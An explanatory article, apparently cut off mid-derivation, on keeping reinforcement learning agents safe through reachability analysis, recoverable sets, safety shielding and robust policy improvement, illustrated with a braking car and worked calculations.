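# Reachability analysis and robust policy improvement for keeping reinforcement learning agents in safe regions

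## The problem and what the two methods promise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. An error in a car or a helicopter can wreck the machine or kill somebody, so engineers have looked for ways to let an agent learn with a more trustworthy safeguard in place. Reachability analysis, which comes from control engineering, computes the situations from which a system can still stay safe and lets the agent act freely within them. Robust policy improvement, which comes from operations research, accepts a new way of acting only if it earns at least as much reward as the current one under every model of the world that is plausible given the data. Researchers have applied learned versions of reachability analysis to four-legged robots, fixed-wing aircraft and driving among other road users,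 according to the tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026).

### A car, a wall and a brake

An agent drives a car down a straight track towards a wall, and it earns reward for getting quickly to a mark just in front of the wall. The *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, here the distance to the wall and the speed. In each state the agent takes an *action*, so much throttle or so much brake, and its *policy* is the rule that gives the action in each state. A *model* predicts the next state from the present state and the action. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (the name is that of the differential equation behind the computation), give the usual statement of the agent's goal, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

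V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps from state s, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E averages over the random outcomes.

The car can also brake fully, a policy that needs no training. At speed v and deceleration a, it needs v²/2a metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that give 8 metres per second squared on dry asphalt, the stopping distance is 400/16 = 25 metres. If the car is travelling at that speed 40 metres from the wall, the agent can take almost any action for the next moment. At 25 metres it has to brake. At 20 metres the car is still intact, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second.

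The states in which the car touches the wall are the *failure set*, which it must never enter. A car standing still in front of the wall is in a *safe region*, because it can stay there indefinitely. Braking is the *fallback policy*, and the states from which braking stops the car in time make up the *recoverable set*. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses the same arrangement in an experiment with a simulated car, for which coming to a stop is a known safe end state. The recoverable set is closely related to the reach-avoid set, which the overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) defines as the states from which the system can reach a target while respecting its constraints along the way. That definition allows any policy, not just the particular fallback that defines the recoverable set. For the car, the two sets are the same because nothing stops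 it sooner than full braking.

### Why a penalty for crashing does not prevent crashes

Many designers try to keep an agent safe by subtracting points from its reward for every crash. *ROSARL* (2023), a paper on safe learning through reward alone, calls these penalties arbitrary and says that writing a reward for safe behaviour is notoriously difficult.

The agent receives a penalty only after it crashes. Until it has crashed, or has generalised from a similar experience, it has no reason to avoid the wall while it explores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a widely cited survey of research problems about accidents in machine learning, points out that common exploration rules choose actions at random or view untried ones optimistically, and make no attempt to avoid danger. If the agent acts at random in 5% of its steps and spends ten steps of every drive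 close to the last possible braking point, then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of its drives include at least one random action where a wrong action would cause a crash, regardless of the size of the penalty.

An agent that happens to avoid unsafe states during training may not learn that they are unsafe. In the experiments of *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the comparison methods could learn that a state was unsafe only by visiting it and asking a user to label it. They mostly did not visit unsafe states, so they learned nothing about them, and the agent frequently crashed once deployed. The paper's method avoided this problem by having the user judge synthetic trajectories.

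Even an agent that knows the penalty exactly may risk it, because it maximises its average score. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 100 points, and braking late gains 2 points per drive but causes a crash once in a hundred drives. The expected loss is only 1 point per drive, so the agent brakes late. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse the choice here, but the right size depends on a crash probability that the designer does not know beforehand. *ROSARL* looks for the smallest penalty at which an optimal policy makes unsafe states as unlikely as possible. However, the agent reaches an optimal policy only at the end of learning, and the crashes in question happen before then.

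Penalties can still be useful. *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020) compared robot training with and without a penalty for violating safety constraints. Policies trained with the penalty reached high reward by 12,000 steps, while those trained without it took up to 20,000, and training with the penalty was safer. Collisions still occurred, and the policies with the most parameters learned the task but had the most collisions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) used a safety filter, a run-time supervisor that replaces unsafe actions, and penalised the agent in proportion to the size of each correction, so that the agent received the penalty before any violation. According to the paper, this also encourages safety during training but does not enforce it. Older work weighted the expected return by the probability of reaching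 an error state, but Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) note in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that no guarantee could be derived from this approach.

One option is to let the agent explore in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. Amodei and colleagues favour doing as much exploration there as possible, but they expect some will always have to happen in the real world, because a simulator does not capture complex situations perfectly. Another common practice is to hard-code an override, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works as long as only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them.

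The fallback policy can also be a person. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses two fatal crashes of cars with automated driving on public roads, though it does not present either car as a reinforcement learning agent. In Florida in 2016, the driver of a Tesla could have overridden the system but took no action once the danger was close. In Arizona in 2018, the operator of an Uber test car was looking at a phone. In both cases, the human fallback was not available when it was needed. A fallback is useful only in states from which it still works, so someone has to know which states those are.

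### Roads that were not in the training data

So far the brakes have behaved as expected. But if the agent learns on dry asphalt and then drives on a wet road where the brakes give only 4 metres per second squared, its stopping distance at 20 metres per second doubles to 50 metres. At 30 metres from the wall, the agent still calculates that it has 5 metres to spare, although it can no longer stop in time.

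This is *distribution shift*. Amodei and colleagues describe it as training a model on one distribution, p₀, and deploying it on another, p*, with many labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p*. They want the model to often perform well on p*, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. Learned systems tend to fail at detecting their own poor performance. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often assigns high confidence to its mistakes.

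Reweighting, a statistical method, partly solves the problem when only the mix of inputs changes and each input still leads to the same outcomes, an assumption known as covariate shift. It weights every training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). If wet roads make up 1% of the training drives but half of the real ones, each wet example counts 50 times, so the estimate depends on a few drives. A worse problem is that the assumption cannot be tested without labels from p*. Black ice that looks like damp asphalt to the camera violates the assumption, because the input is the same but the car no longer stops.

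An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is too unlike the training data for the model to make reliable predictions about it. For a robot, this includes both strange observations and ordinary-looking situations in which it cannot predict what its own action will do. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give the example of a robot playing Jenga, pulling blocks from a wooden tower, whose training data contain only a few of the many ways the tower can fall. They insist on separating *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data, from noise in the system itself. If a car's brakes vary a little from stop to stop, that is noise, and a model can learn how much they vary. An OOD detector should pick up epistemic uncertainty, such as when the car meets a surface it has never driven on.

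Suppose the detector does pick it up, and an alarm goes off while the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. Seo and colleagues observe that with detection alone, a robot can register its uncertainty but can't act on it.

### The two passages of 2016

In section 7 of their paper, Amodei and colleagues reviewed ways to detect when a model is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, then asked what a system should do next. The natural answer is to ask a human, but in an urgent situation there may not be time. For such cases, they suggested reachability analysis and robust policy improvement as potential methods for deploying conservative policies under uncertainty. They added that, to their knowledge, this work had "not yet been combined" with methods for detecting out-of-distribution failures.

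Most machine learning systems, they argued, come with a brittle implicit contract: performance will be good only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is hard to check and rare in practice. Reachability analysis offers a better contract, in which the designer optimises performance on condition that a known conservative policy can always reach a safe region.

For reachability analysis, Amodei and colleagues cited two works. Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (1999), in *Controllers for Reachability Specifications for Hybrid Systems*, treat systems that mix continuous motion with discrete modes, such as an aircraft with several flight modes. They first find the least restrictive class of controllers that keeps the system safe, then optimise efficiency within that class, which is close to the contract as Amodei and colleagues phrase it. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A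 Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, start with a target set of unsafe states, for instance two aircraft within five miles of each other, and compute every state from which a worst-case opponent can force the system into that set. For an aircraft, this dangerous zone extends many miles ahead and hardly at all behind. The computation also yields the evasive action, so their method doesn't require knowing the conservative policy in advance.

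A robust Markov decision process is a decision problem whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within a given set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), the reference for robust policy improvement, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem build that set from past observations so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. They then find the policy with the best worst case over the set.

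The remark about combination was true as far as its writers knew at the time, but it no longer describes the field. Fisac and colleagues (2017) combined reachability analysis with an online check for flight behaviour that the model does not explain, and Seo and colleagues (2025) built a calibrated out-of-distribution detector into the reachability computation.

### What each method guarantees

Amodei and colleagues mention the two methods together, and both keep something conservative in reserve, but they guarantee different things. Reachability analysis is about which states the system can reach or avoid. It judges a trajectory by its worst single moment rather than by the sum of rewards in the formula above, so a hundred good seconds do not make up for one collision with the wall. It also assumes the most harmful disturbance within a stated bound instead of averaging over chance.

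Robust policy improvement compares the expected return of a new policy with that of a *baseline policy*, the one already in use. Suppose the baseline earns 50 points per drive and never crashes. A new policy earns 60 points for a completed drive and −100 for a crash, and the plausible models put its crash probability between 1% and 3%. Under the worst of these models, it earns an average of 0.97 × 60 − 0.03 × 100 = 55.2 points per drive. It beats the baseline under every plausible model, so it passes, even though it may crash on up to 3% of drives. With a crash penalty of 500, its worst-case return would be 43.2 points and it would fail, so someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be. The test also doesn't require that the car be able to get back to a safe region from wherever the new policy takes it.

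Conversely, the reachability guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent earns any reward. A car that never leaves the start line satisfies the guarantee but earns nothing. How much reward the agent earns within the recoverable set depends on the learning algorithm.

Both guarantees also depend on a set that someone chose beforehand, which is the disturbance bound for reachability analysis and the set of plausible models for robust policy improvement. Fisac and colleagues point out that in reachability analysis a generous bound shrinks the region in which the agent may act freely, while a tight one may leave out disturbances that actually occur. If the designer allows for brakes as weak as 4 metres per second squared, the agent has to start braking 50 metres from the wall even on a dry day. If ice then reduces braking to 1 metre per second squared, the car still hits the wall at about 17 metres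 per second.

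## What has to be specified for the guarantee to hold

A designer has to specify seven things before anyone can prove that the car will never hit the wall: the disturbance bound, the failure set, the safe region, the dynamics with their control limits, the fallback policy, the time horizon and the starting state.

### The failure set

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a domain expert specifies the failure set before any computation starts. This choice can make even stopping a failure. The running example in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* is a small car on a race track, which fails if it leaves the track or if its speed falls below 0.1 metres per second or rises above 1.5. The car therefore cannot brake to a halt as a fallback and can stay safe only by continuing to drive round the track.

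The state has to contain everything needed to recognise a failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) considers cars that must avoid obstacles in places they have never driven. The method assumes accurate sensors and includes the obstacles' positions in the state, which can make the state very large.

Sometimes the designer cannot say in advance which states are unsafe. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) let the agent measure a safety feature as it explores, and they define a state as unsafe if the feature is below a threshold. They point out that an agent with no prior knowledge of the feature cannot avoid unsafe states, so they assume a limit on how quickly the feature changes between states. Ignoring measurement error, if the feature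 changes by at most 1 unit per metre and the agent measures 5 where the threshold is 3, then every state within 2 metres is safe.

### The safe region

The safe region must lie outside the failure set, and the system must be able to stay in the region. A set is *control-invariant* if from every state in it some action keeps the system inside, and *forward-invariant* under a policy if that policy's actions do so. A designer who names a fallback policy needs the region to be forward-invariant under that policy, because control invariance only guarantees that some policy can keep the system inside.

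The simplest safe regions are points of rest, such as a quadcopter hovering or a walking robot standing upright. Some of these are unstable. In the cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart balances a pole, a tiny push topples a motionless upright pole. Bastani therefore surrounds the point of rest with a region in which a feedback controller provably keeps the pole up. The proof requires the dynamics to be polynomial. For other systems, Bastani uses polynomial approximations, which lose the formal guarantee, although he says that safety holds in practice. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes an alternative in which the system returns to safe states it has already visited.

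A designer can also omit the safe region and require only that the system stay out of the failure set forever. This suits the race-track car, which has nowhere to stop, and it avoids excluding a state merely because the system can't reach the designer's chosen region from it. However, requiring the system to reach a region makes the check finite. A simulation of braking can stop once the car is standing still, but simulating a few laps does not establish that a car will stay on the track forever.

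### Dynamics, control limits and disturbances

In discrete time, the designer writes the dynamics as

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ, dₖ), with aₖ in A and dₖ in D(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state at step k, f is the known model, A is the set of actions the machine can physically carry out, dₖ is whatever the model leaves out, and D(sₖ) is the disturbance bound. The limits in A are essential. If the brakes could be arbitrarily strong, the car could stop from any distance, and every state short of the wall would be recoverable.

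Fisac and colleagues let the bound vary with the state. A designer could assume that braking may be as weak as 4 metres per second squared on a shaded bend where ice forms, but no weaker than 7 on an open road. The car then does not have to drive as slowly on the open road as it does on the bend.

The designer also has to decide what the disturbance may depend on. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* treats it as an opponent who sees the system's current action, but not its future ones, and picks the most harmful response. Real wind doesn't respond to steering, but it could happen to be the worst possible wind for the action just taken, so a worst-case guarantee has to cover that case.

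Guaranteeing safety with certainty requires a bound that contains every disturbance, but normally distributed noise has no largest value. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) therefore aim for safety with high probability. They call a state *ε robustly recoverable* if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the fallback brings the system to the safe region without failure. They estimate this from randomly simulated runs, so there is also a small probability δ that a state wrongly passes the check.

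Probabilistic guarantees let a designer disregard very rare disturbances that would otherwise leave the agent almost no room to act. But the risk of failure accumulates with each use of the fallback. If the fallback takes control 100 times and each takeover fails independently with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A worst-case guarantee does not weaken with repeated use, as long as disturbances stay within the bound it assumes.

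### A fixed fallback or an optimised one

Suppose that instead of a wall there is a narrow obstacle on a wide road, and the car has to move 2 metres sideways to clear it. If the car is treated as a point and its tyres can provide 8 metres per second squared in any direction, moving 2 metres sideways takes √(2 × 2/8), or about 0.7 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels about 14 metres in that time, but it needs 25 metres to stop. If it starts 20 metres away, it will hit the obstacle if its fallback can only brake and miss it if its fallback can swerve. A system whose fixed fallback is braking must therefore avoid states from which a better driver could easily escape.

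Reachability analysis can compute the policy that is best at staying safe and the largest possible safe set. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, no stationary policy (one that chooses actions based only on the current state) can guarantee safety forever when starting outside this set.

A fixed fallback takes little computation to check and can be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. In Bastani's method, the supervisor simulates the fallback from one state at a time while the system is running, instead of solving the problem for all states beforehand. His fallback consists of a *recovery policy* that drives the robot to a point of rest and another policy that holds it there. Any recovery policy will do, even one learned by reinforcement learning, because only the states from which it demonstrably works count as recoverable. A poor recovery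 policy therefore restricts what the agent can do without making it less safe. With no recovery policy at all, only the points of rest are recoverable, and the robot never moves.

Designers still have to supply much of this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data but assumes that a linear backup policy and its invariant set are given.

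### The horizon and the starting state

A guarantee for a limited time is enough if the danger ends within that time, as it does for an aircraft that only has to stay clear of others until it lands. But such a guarantee can be useless for the car. If the car is 61 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, it can coast for three seconds without a collision and satisfy a three-second guarantee, but it will then be 1 metre from the wall and unable to stop in time.

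A finite check can protect the agent indefinitely if the checked trajectory ends in a safe region. Bastani gives the fallback N steps to get there and treats the state as unrecoverable if it takes longer. For example, full braking from 20 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps of a tenth of a second. If N is less than 25, the supervisor rejects some recoverable states, but it never accepts an unrecoverable one.

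The check has to cover the whole period, not only its end, because two aircraft can pass dangerously close after one minute and be far apart after two. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* therefore distinguishes two groups of starting states. The reachable *set* contains those from which the system can enter the target at exactly the final time, and the reachable *tube* contains those from which it can do so at any time up to then. Checking only at discrete steps can also miss a danger. If the steps are a tenth of a second apart, the car covers 2 metres between checks and could hit a thin post that neither check detects. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* advises designers to consider safety between the steps as well.

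Finally, the system has to start somewhere safe. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless otherwise. They require a starting set in which the agent can get from any state to any other without leaving the set. A single state is enough if some action keeps the agent there, as with a parked car.

### The recoverable set and its other names

Let F be the failure set, S the safe region and π the fallback policy. A state s₀ is in the recoverable set R if, for every sequence of disturbances within the bound, following π from s₀ brings the system into S at some step t ≤ N, and none of the states s₀, s₁, …, sₜ is in F. The arrival time t may depend on the disturbances, since the car stops sooner on a road with better grip. Bastani's definition of recoverable states is almost the same but doesn't include disturbances.

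Other authors define related sets under different names. Their definitions differ in which policies they allow, what the system has to achieve and how they treat disturbances.

| Name | Policy | Requirement | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable set | The given fallback | Reach S within N steps without entering F | All within the bound |
| Reach-avoid set | Any | Reach a target without violating constraints | Worst case, where the model has any |
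| Viability kernel | Any | Stay out of F forever | None |
| Discriminating kernel | Any | Stay out of F forever | Worst case |
| Maximal robust controlled invariant set | Any | Stay forever in one set outside F | All within the bound |

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between staying safe and reaching a target state with a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground, where gravity is stronger lower down. The ship can be in one of five states, numbered 1 to 5, and state 5 is a crash. In each state it can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or let itself fall. In state 3, only one of these actions avoids a crash, and none takes the ship back to state 1 or 2. State 3 therefore belongs to the viability kernel, but not to the set of states from which the ship can reach state 1. In state 4, the ship has not yet crashed but can no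 longer avoid crashing.

If all three sets are computed for the same bound and the system can be held in the safe region S, the recoverable set lies inside the reach-avoid set for S. The reach-avoid set lies inside the discriminating kernel, because a system that reaches S can stay there forever.

Fisac and colleagues note that the last two sets in the table are the same. If the system can avoid failure forever from some state, it has a first move that leads to another such state, so it never has to leave the discriminating kernel. Conversely, a system that can stay forever in a set outside F can avoid failure forever. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) defines the largest such set, for a system without disturbances, as the union of all safe invariant sets. The union is invariant because each of its states belongs to one of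 those sets and has an action that keeps the system in that set.

### The proof and its assumptions

The guarantee is that the system never fails and that, at every step, the fallback can still bring it to the safe region within N steps. It rests on six assumptions:

- *Start:* the first state s₀ lies in R.
- *Observation:* the supervisor knows the current state.
- *Model:* at every step, the real next state is f(s, a, d) for some d in D(s).
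- *Acceptance:* the supervisor passes the agent's action a only if f(s, a, d) lies in R for every d in D(s). Otherwise the fallback acts.
- *Authority:* the fallback's action is within the control limits and takes effect in the same step.
- *Holding:* S contains no failure state, and from any state in S the fallback keeps the system in S for every d in D(s).

The proof shows by induction that the first state is in R, and that whenever one state is in R, so is the next. The first part is the *start* assumption. For the second, suppose that sₖ is in R.

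If the supervisor passes the agent's action, it has tested the action from the true state (*observation*), and every next state that the bound allows is in R (*acceptance*). The real next state, sₖ₊₁, is one of these (*model*), so it is in R.

If the supervisor rejects the action, the fallback acts instead, by *authority* and *observation*. Suppose sₖ is outside S. Because sₖ is in R, the fallback reaches S within N steps under every sequence of allowed disturbances. This includes every such sequence that begins with the disturbance that just occurred, which is within the bound by *model*. The fallback therefore needs at most N − 1 steps from sₖ₊₁, so sₖ₊₁ is in R. If sₖ is already in S, then sₖ₊₁ is also in S by *holding* and *model*, and it is in R because every state in S belongs to R with an arrival time of zero.

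Every state the system visits is therefore in R. By definition, R contains no failure states, and the fallback reaches S within N steps from any state in R, which completes the proof. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bases the same induction on the facts that all recoverable states are safe and that the backup policy never takes the system out of the set of recoverable states.

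None of the six assumptions concerns the agent's own policy, so the proof holds even if that policy is an untrained neural network that proposes actions at random.

For example, suppose the brakes slow the car by at least 7 metres per second squared, so that it needs at most 400/14, or 28.6, metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The car is travelling at that speed, 32 metres from the wall, and the agent proposes to hold its speed for a tenth of a second. That would take the car to 30 metres, from which it can still stop, so the supervisor allows it. The agent then proposes the same action again, which would take the car to 28 metres, where a stop is no longer guaranteed. The supervisor brakes at 30 metres instead, and the car stops at least 1.4 metres short of the wall.

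Fisac and colleagues prove that the *model* assumption can be weaker in continuous time, where a disturbance bound that is correct along the boundary of a safe set is enough for the optimal safe policy to keep the system inside. The state changes without jumps, so it can leave the set only by crossing the boundary. In discrete time, the state can jump over the boundary from the interior, so the bound has to be correct at every step.

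The *holding* assumption is easy to violate by accident. Suppose a designer labels as safe every state more than 10 metres from the wall, regardless of speed. A car 15 metres away and approaching at 20 metres per second is already in the "safe region", so it counts as recoverable with an arrival time of zero. The supervisor lets the agent drive into this state, and even if the fallback immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car hits the wall at √(400 − 240), or about 13 metres per second. The induction fails when sₖ is in S, because nothing ensures that the next state is also in S. Requiring the car to be stationary as well fixes the definition.

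### Returning home with a set probability

Some years before these shielding methods, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, required an exploring agent to remain able to return to its starting state. Most exploration algorithms at the time assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that an agent could eventually reach any state from any other. Moldovan and Abbeel write that under this assumption "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", but a helicopter can't recover from a crash.

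Their agent is uncertain about how the world works, so it assigns probabilities to different possible models. It starts in a home state s₀ and explores until somebody recalls it at a random time T. Its exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

E[ Pr( πᵣ reaches s₀ from s_T ) ] ≥ δ

where s_T is the state in which the recall finds the agent, and E averages over both the possible models and the ways the outward trip could go. The same return policy has to serve for all the models. If the way back leads through one of two passages, and the agent cannot tell which is open, it is not enough to know that one of them must be.

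Moldovan and Abbeel also warn against planning with the average of the models. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying is sure to get up eventually, but the real rover has a 50% chance of staying at the bottom forever.

They also argue that designers should define safety by policies rather than by sets of states. In one example, two policies take the same action in the same state, but one satisfies a safety level of 0.8 while the other is certain to end in a state with no way out. The example seems to count against the recoverable set only because it tolerates some risk, which adds up when the agent takes it repeatedly. Where safety has to be certain, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows that a set is enough, because the safe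 policies are exactly those that take only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the largest safe set.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They use the average model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty, so the result is a lower bound on the true probability of returning. In their terrain problems, the penalty for a move that is possible with probability p is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 when p is 0.8 and zero when the agent knows whether the move will succeed. The agent first computes the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps the bound above δ, and repeats both calculations as it learns more.

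They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre. Radio instructions from Earth took 16.6 minutes to arrive, and the real rover they had in mind could drive about 20 metres in that time, so it had to navigate by itself. The terrain came from orbital height measurements, divided into squares of 20 by 20 metres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees without slipping. It could therefore go down by up to 20 metres between neighbouring squares but up by only about 1.75 metres, so many descents were irreversible.

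A conventional explorer, which went where it expected to learn most, soon got stuck in a crater. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much each explorer learned by how far the *entropy* of its height map, a measure of uncertainty, fell over 15,000 steps. It fell by 3,214 for the conventional explorer. For the safe explorer, it fell by 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Safe exploration was impossible with δ at 1.0. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn more, but the best of these results came from a setting that allowed up to a 30% chance of not getting home. An explorer that used the average model without the penalty did as badly as the conventional one, even with δ at 0.98.

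This was one simulated landscape, and a rover is an easy case in one respect, because it can stop on any square while it plans, unlike a car moving at 20 metres per second. Fisac and colleagues took inspiration from the probabilistic analysis but objected that grid worlds don't capture how critical the dynamics are in many real safety problems.

Turchetta and colleagues also required a way back but avoided the large optimisation that Moldovan and Abbeel's agent solves at every step. Their agent knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe. It starts with a set of states it knows to be safe, then adds every state that it can classify as safe and from which a single action leads into the set. It repeats this step until the set stops growing. The final set contains every state from which the agent has a safe way back, however long.

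## Computing the states from which the safe region can be reached

Turchetta and colleagues' agent expands its safe set from states it already knows are safe. A designer with a model of the system can instead start with all non-failure states and remove those from which no action is guaranteed to prevent failure.

### Striking out states on a grid

In a coarse model of the car, the distance to the wall is a whole number of squares from 1 to 8 and the speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step, which makes 32 states. At each step the agent lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The road is slippery, so a moving car may slide one extra square. The car fails when it reaches the wall.

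The designer strikes out a state if every action in it could lead, with or without a slide, to a failure or to a state already struck out. The designer repeats this for the remaining states until a pass strikes out nothing.

At speed 2, the best action is to slow to speed 1, which moves the car one square, or two if it slides, so the first pass removes distances 1 and 2. At speed 3, the best action is to slow to speed 2, which can move the car three squares, so the first pass removes distances 1 to 3. The second pass removes distances 4 and 5 at speed 3. A car there survives the next step, but it may arrive at speed 2 and distance 1 or 2, and those states have already been removed. The third pass removes no more states.

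| Speed | Distances struck out in pass 1 | Distances struck out in pass 2 | Distances that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1 to 8 |
| 1 | none | none | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | none | 3 to 8 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 to 8 |

That leaves 25 states. On a road where the car never slid, 28 would remain.

This procedure is *backward induction* on sets. Let K₀ be the set of all states outside the failure set F. With w for the disturbance (the car example below needs d for distance), each pass computes

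Kᵢ₊₁ = { s in Kᵢ : for some action a, f(s, a, w) is in Kᵢ for every w in D(s) }

On a finite grid the passes must end, because each one except the last removes at least one state. The final set is the discriminating kernel, from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Kᵢ contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure for i steps, so ending the passes early is dangerous. After one pass, a car at speed 3 and distance 5 still counts as safe, although it may be about to enter a state from which it cannot stop.

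The designer computes the recoverable set by starting with the safe region, here the eight states in which the car stands still, and repeatedly adding every state from which the fallback is certain to land in the set so far. Braking from speed 1 adds eight states, braking from speed 2 adds six and braking from speed 3 adds three. The result is the same 25 states, because no other action can save the car from a state where braking fails. Stopping this version early only leaves out some recoverable states, as does choosing too small an N.

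According to Mitchell and colleagues, researchers have had considerable success computing reachable sets for purely discrete systems. Continuous motion is harder to handle because a set then contains infinitely many states, which no computer can go through one by one.

### Why the computation runs backwards

A simulation follows the system forwards along one trajectory at a time, and a forward reachability algorithm follows all trajectories from a set of starting states. Mitchell shows in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that forward reachability can give the wrong answer when the question is whether some safe policy exists.

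His example is a point that moves right at a speed of 1 and can steer up or down at a speed of up to 1. It starts somewhere in a rectangle whose right edge is at position 2, and it has to avoid an unsafe rectangle that begins at position 5. Both rectangles are centred on the same horizontal line, and each is either 4 or 8 units tall. The hardest start is the middle of the right edge, from which the point can climb 3 units in the 3 seconds before it reaches the unsafe rectangle. This is enough to clear an unsafe rectangle 4 units tall, which rises 2 units above the centre line, but not one 8 units tall, which rises 4. Whether the point can avoid the unsafe rectangle from every start therefore depends on the height of that rectangle, not on the height of the starting rectangle.

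Backward computation finds the states from which the point cannot avoid the unsafe rectangle. Outside the rectangle, these states form a triangle in front of it, with its tip at position 3 for the low rectangle and position 1 for the tall one. Only the tall rectangle's triangle overlaps the starting rectangle, which is correct in all cases.

The corresponding forward computation finds the positions that, for every way of steering, will be reached from at least one starting point. These form a triangle in front of the *starting* rectangle, with its tip at 4 or 6. If the starting rectangle is tall and the unsafe one is low, the triangle overlaps the unsafe rectangle even though every start is safe, and if the heights are swapped, there is no overlap even though some starts cannot avoid a collision. These results are wrong because the starting point that collides can be different for each way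 of steering, whereas the designer wants to know whether a given starting point has a way of steering that avoids every collision.

If the policy is fixed, the disturbance is the only input left undetermined, and the designer assumes the worst case for it. Mitchell proves that forward and backward computation then lead to the same conclusion, so a designer who has already chosen a fallback policy can use either.

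### Safety as a game

In a continuous system, the designer measures how close the system comes to failure rather than only whether it fails. Let l(s) be the margin in state s, a continuous function that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For the car, the margin is its distance to the wall. The score of a trajectory is the smallest margin along it. The controller maximizes this score, and the disturbance minimizes it. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes this approach as turning a "game of kind", which one side wins or loses, into a "game of degree", which has a numerical outcome.

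The outcome when both sides play their best is the *safety value*:

V(s) = min over β, max over a(·), of the smallest l(s_τ) at any time τ ≥ 0

Here a(·) is the controller's whole sequence of actions, s_τ is the state at time τ, and β is the rule for how the disturbance responds to each action as it happens. Strictly, the minimum and maximum are limits that choices can approach but may not reach, which matters for states where V is exactly zero.

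Mitchell and colleagues give the disturbance this advantage deliberately, because they would rather overestimate the unsafe set than underestimate it. They concede that treating an unknown quantity as an opponent can be too pessimistic when the quantity is constant. For example, the load in a car's boot does not change while the car brakes, but in the game it could change from one instant to the next.

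### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

Backward induction carries over to V if the designer considers a very short time step Δt. Let V(s, t) be the safety value when the game runs from time t to a final time T. The smallest margin from now on is either the margin now or the smallest margin after the next step:

V(s, t) = min{ l(s), maxₐ min_w V(s + f(s, a, w)Δt, t + Δt) }

Here f gives the rate at which the state changes, rather than the next state as in the discrete model. Over a short step, V changes by approximately Δt times (∂V/∂t + ∇V·f), where ∇V is the gradient, the list of rates at which V changes with each state variable. Subtracting V(s, t) from both sides and letting Δt shrink to zero gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*, which Fisac and colleagues use in this form:

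0 = min{ l(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + maxₐ min_w ∇V·f(s, a, w) }, with V(s, T) = l(s)

The parts have the following meanings:

- *l(s) − V(s, t)* is the present margin minus the smallest margin still to be expected. It can't be negative, because the present moment is one of those that count.
- *∇V·f(s, a, w)* is the rate at which the safety value rises or falls as the state moves.
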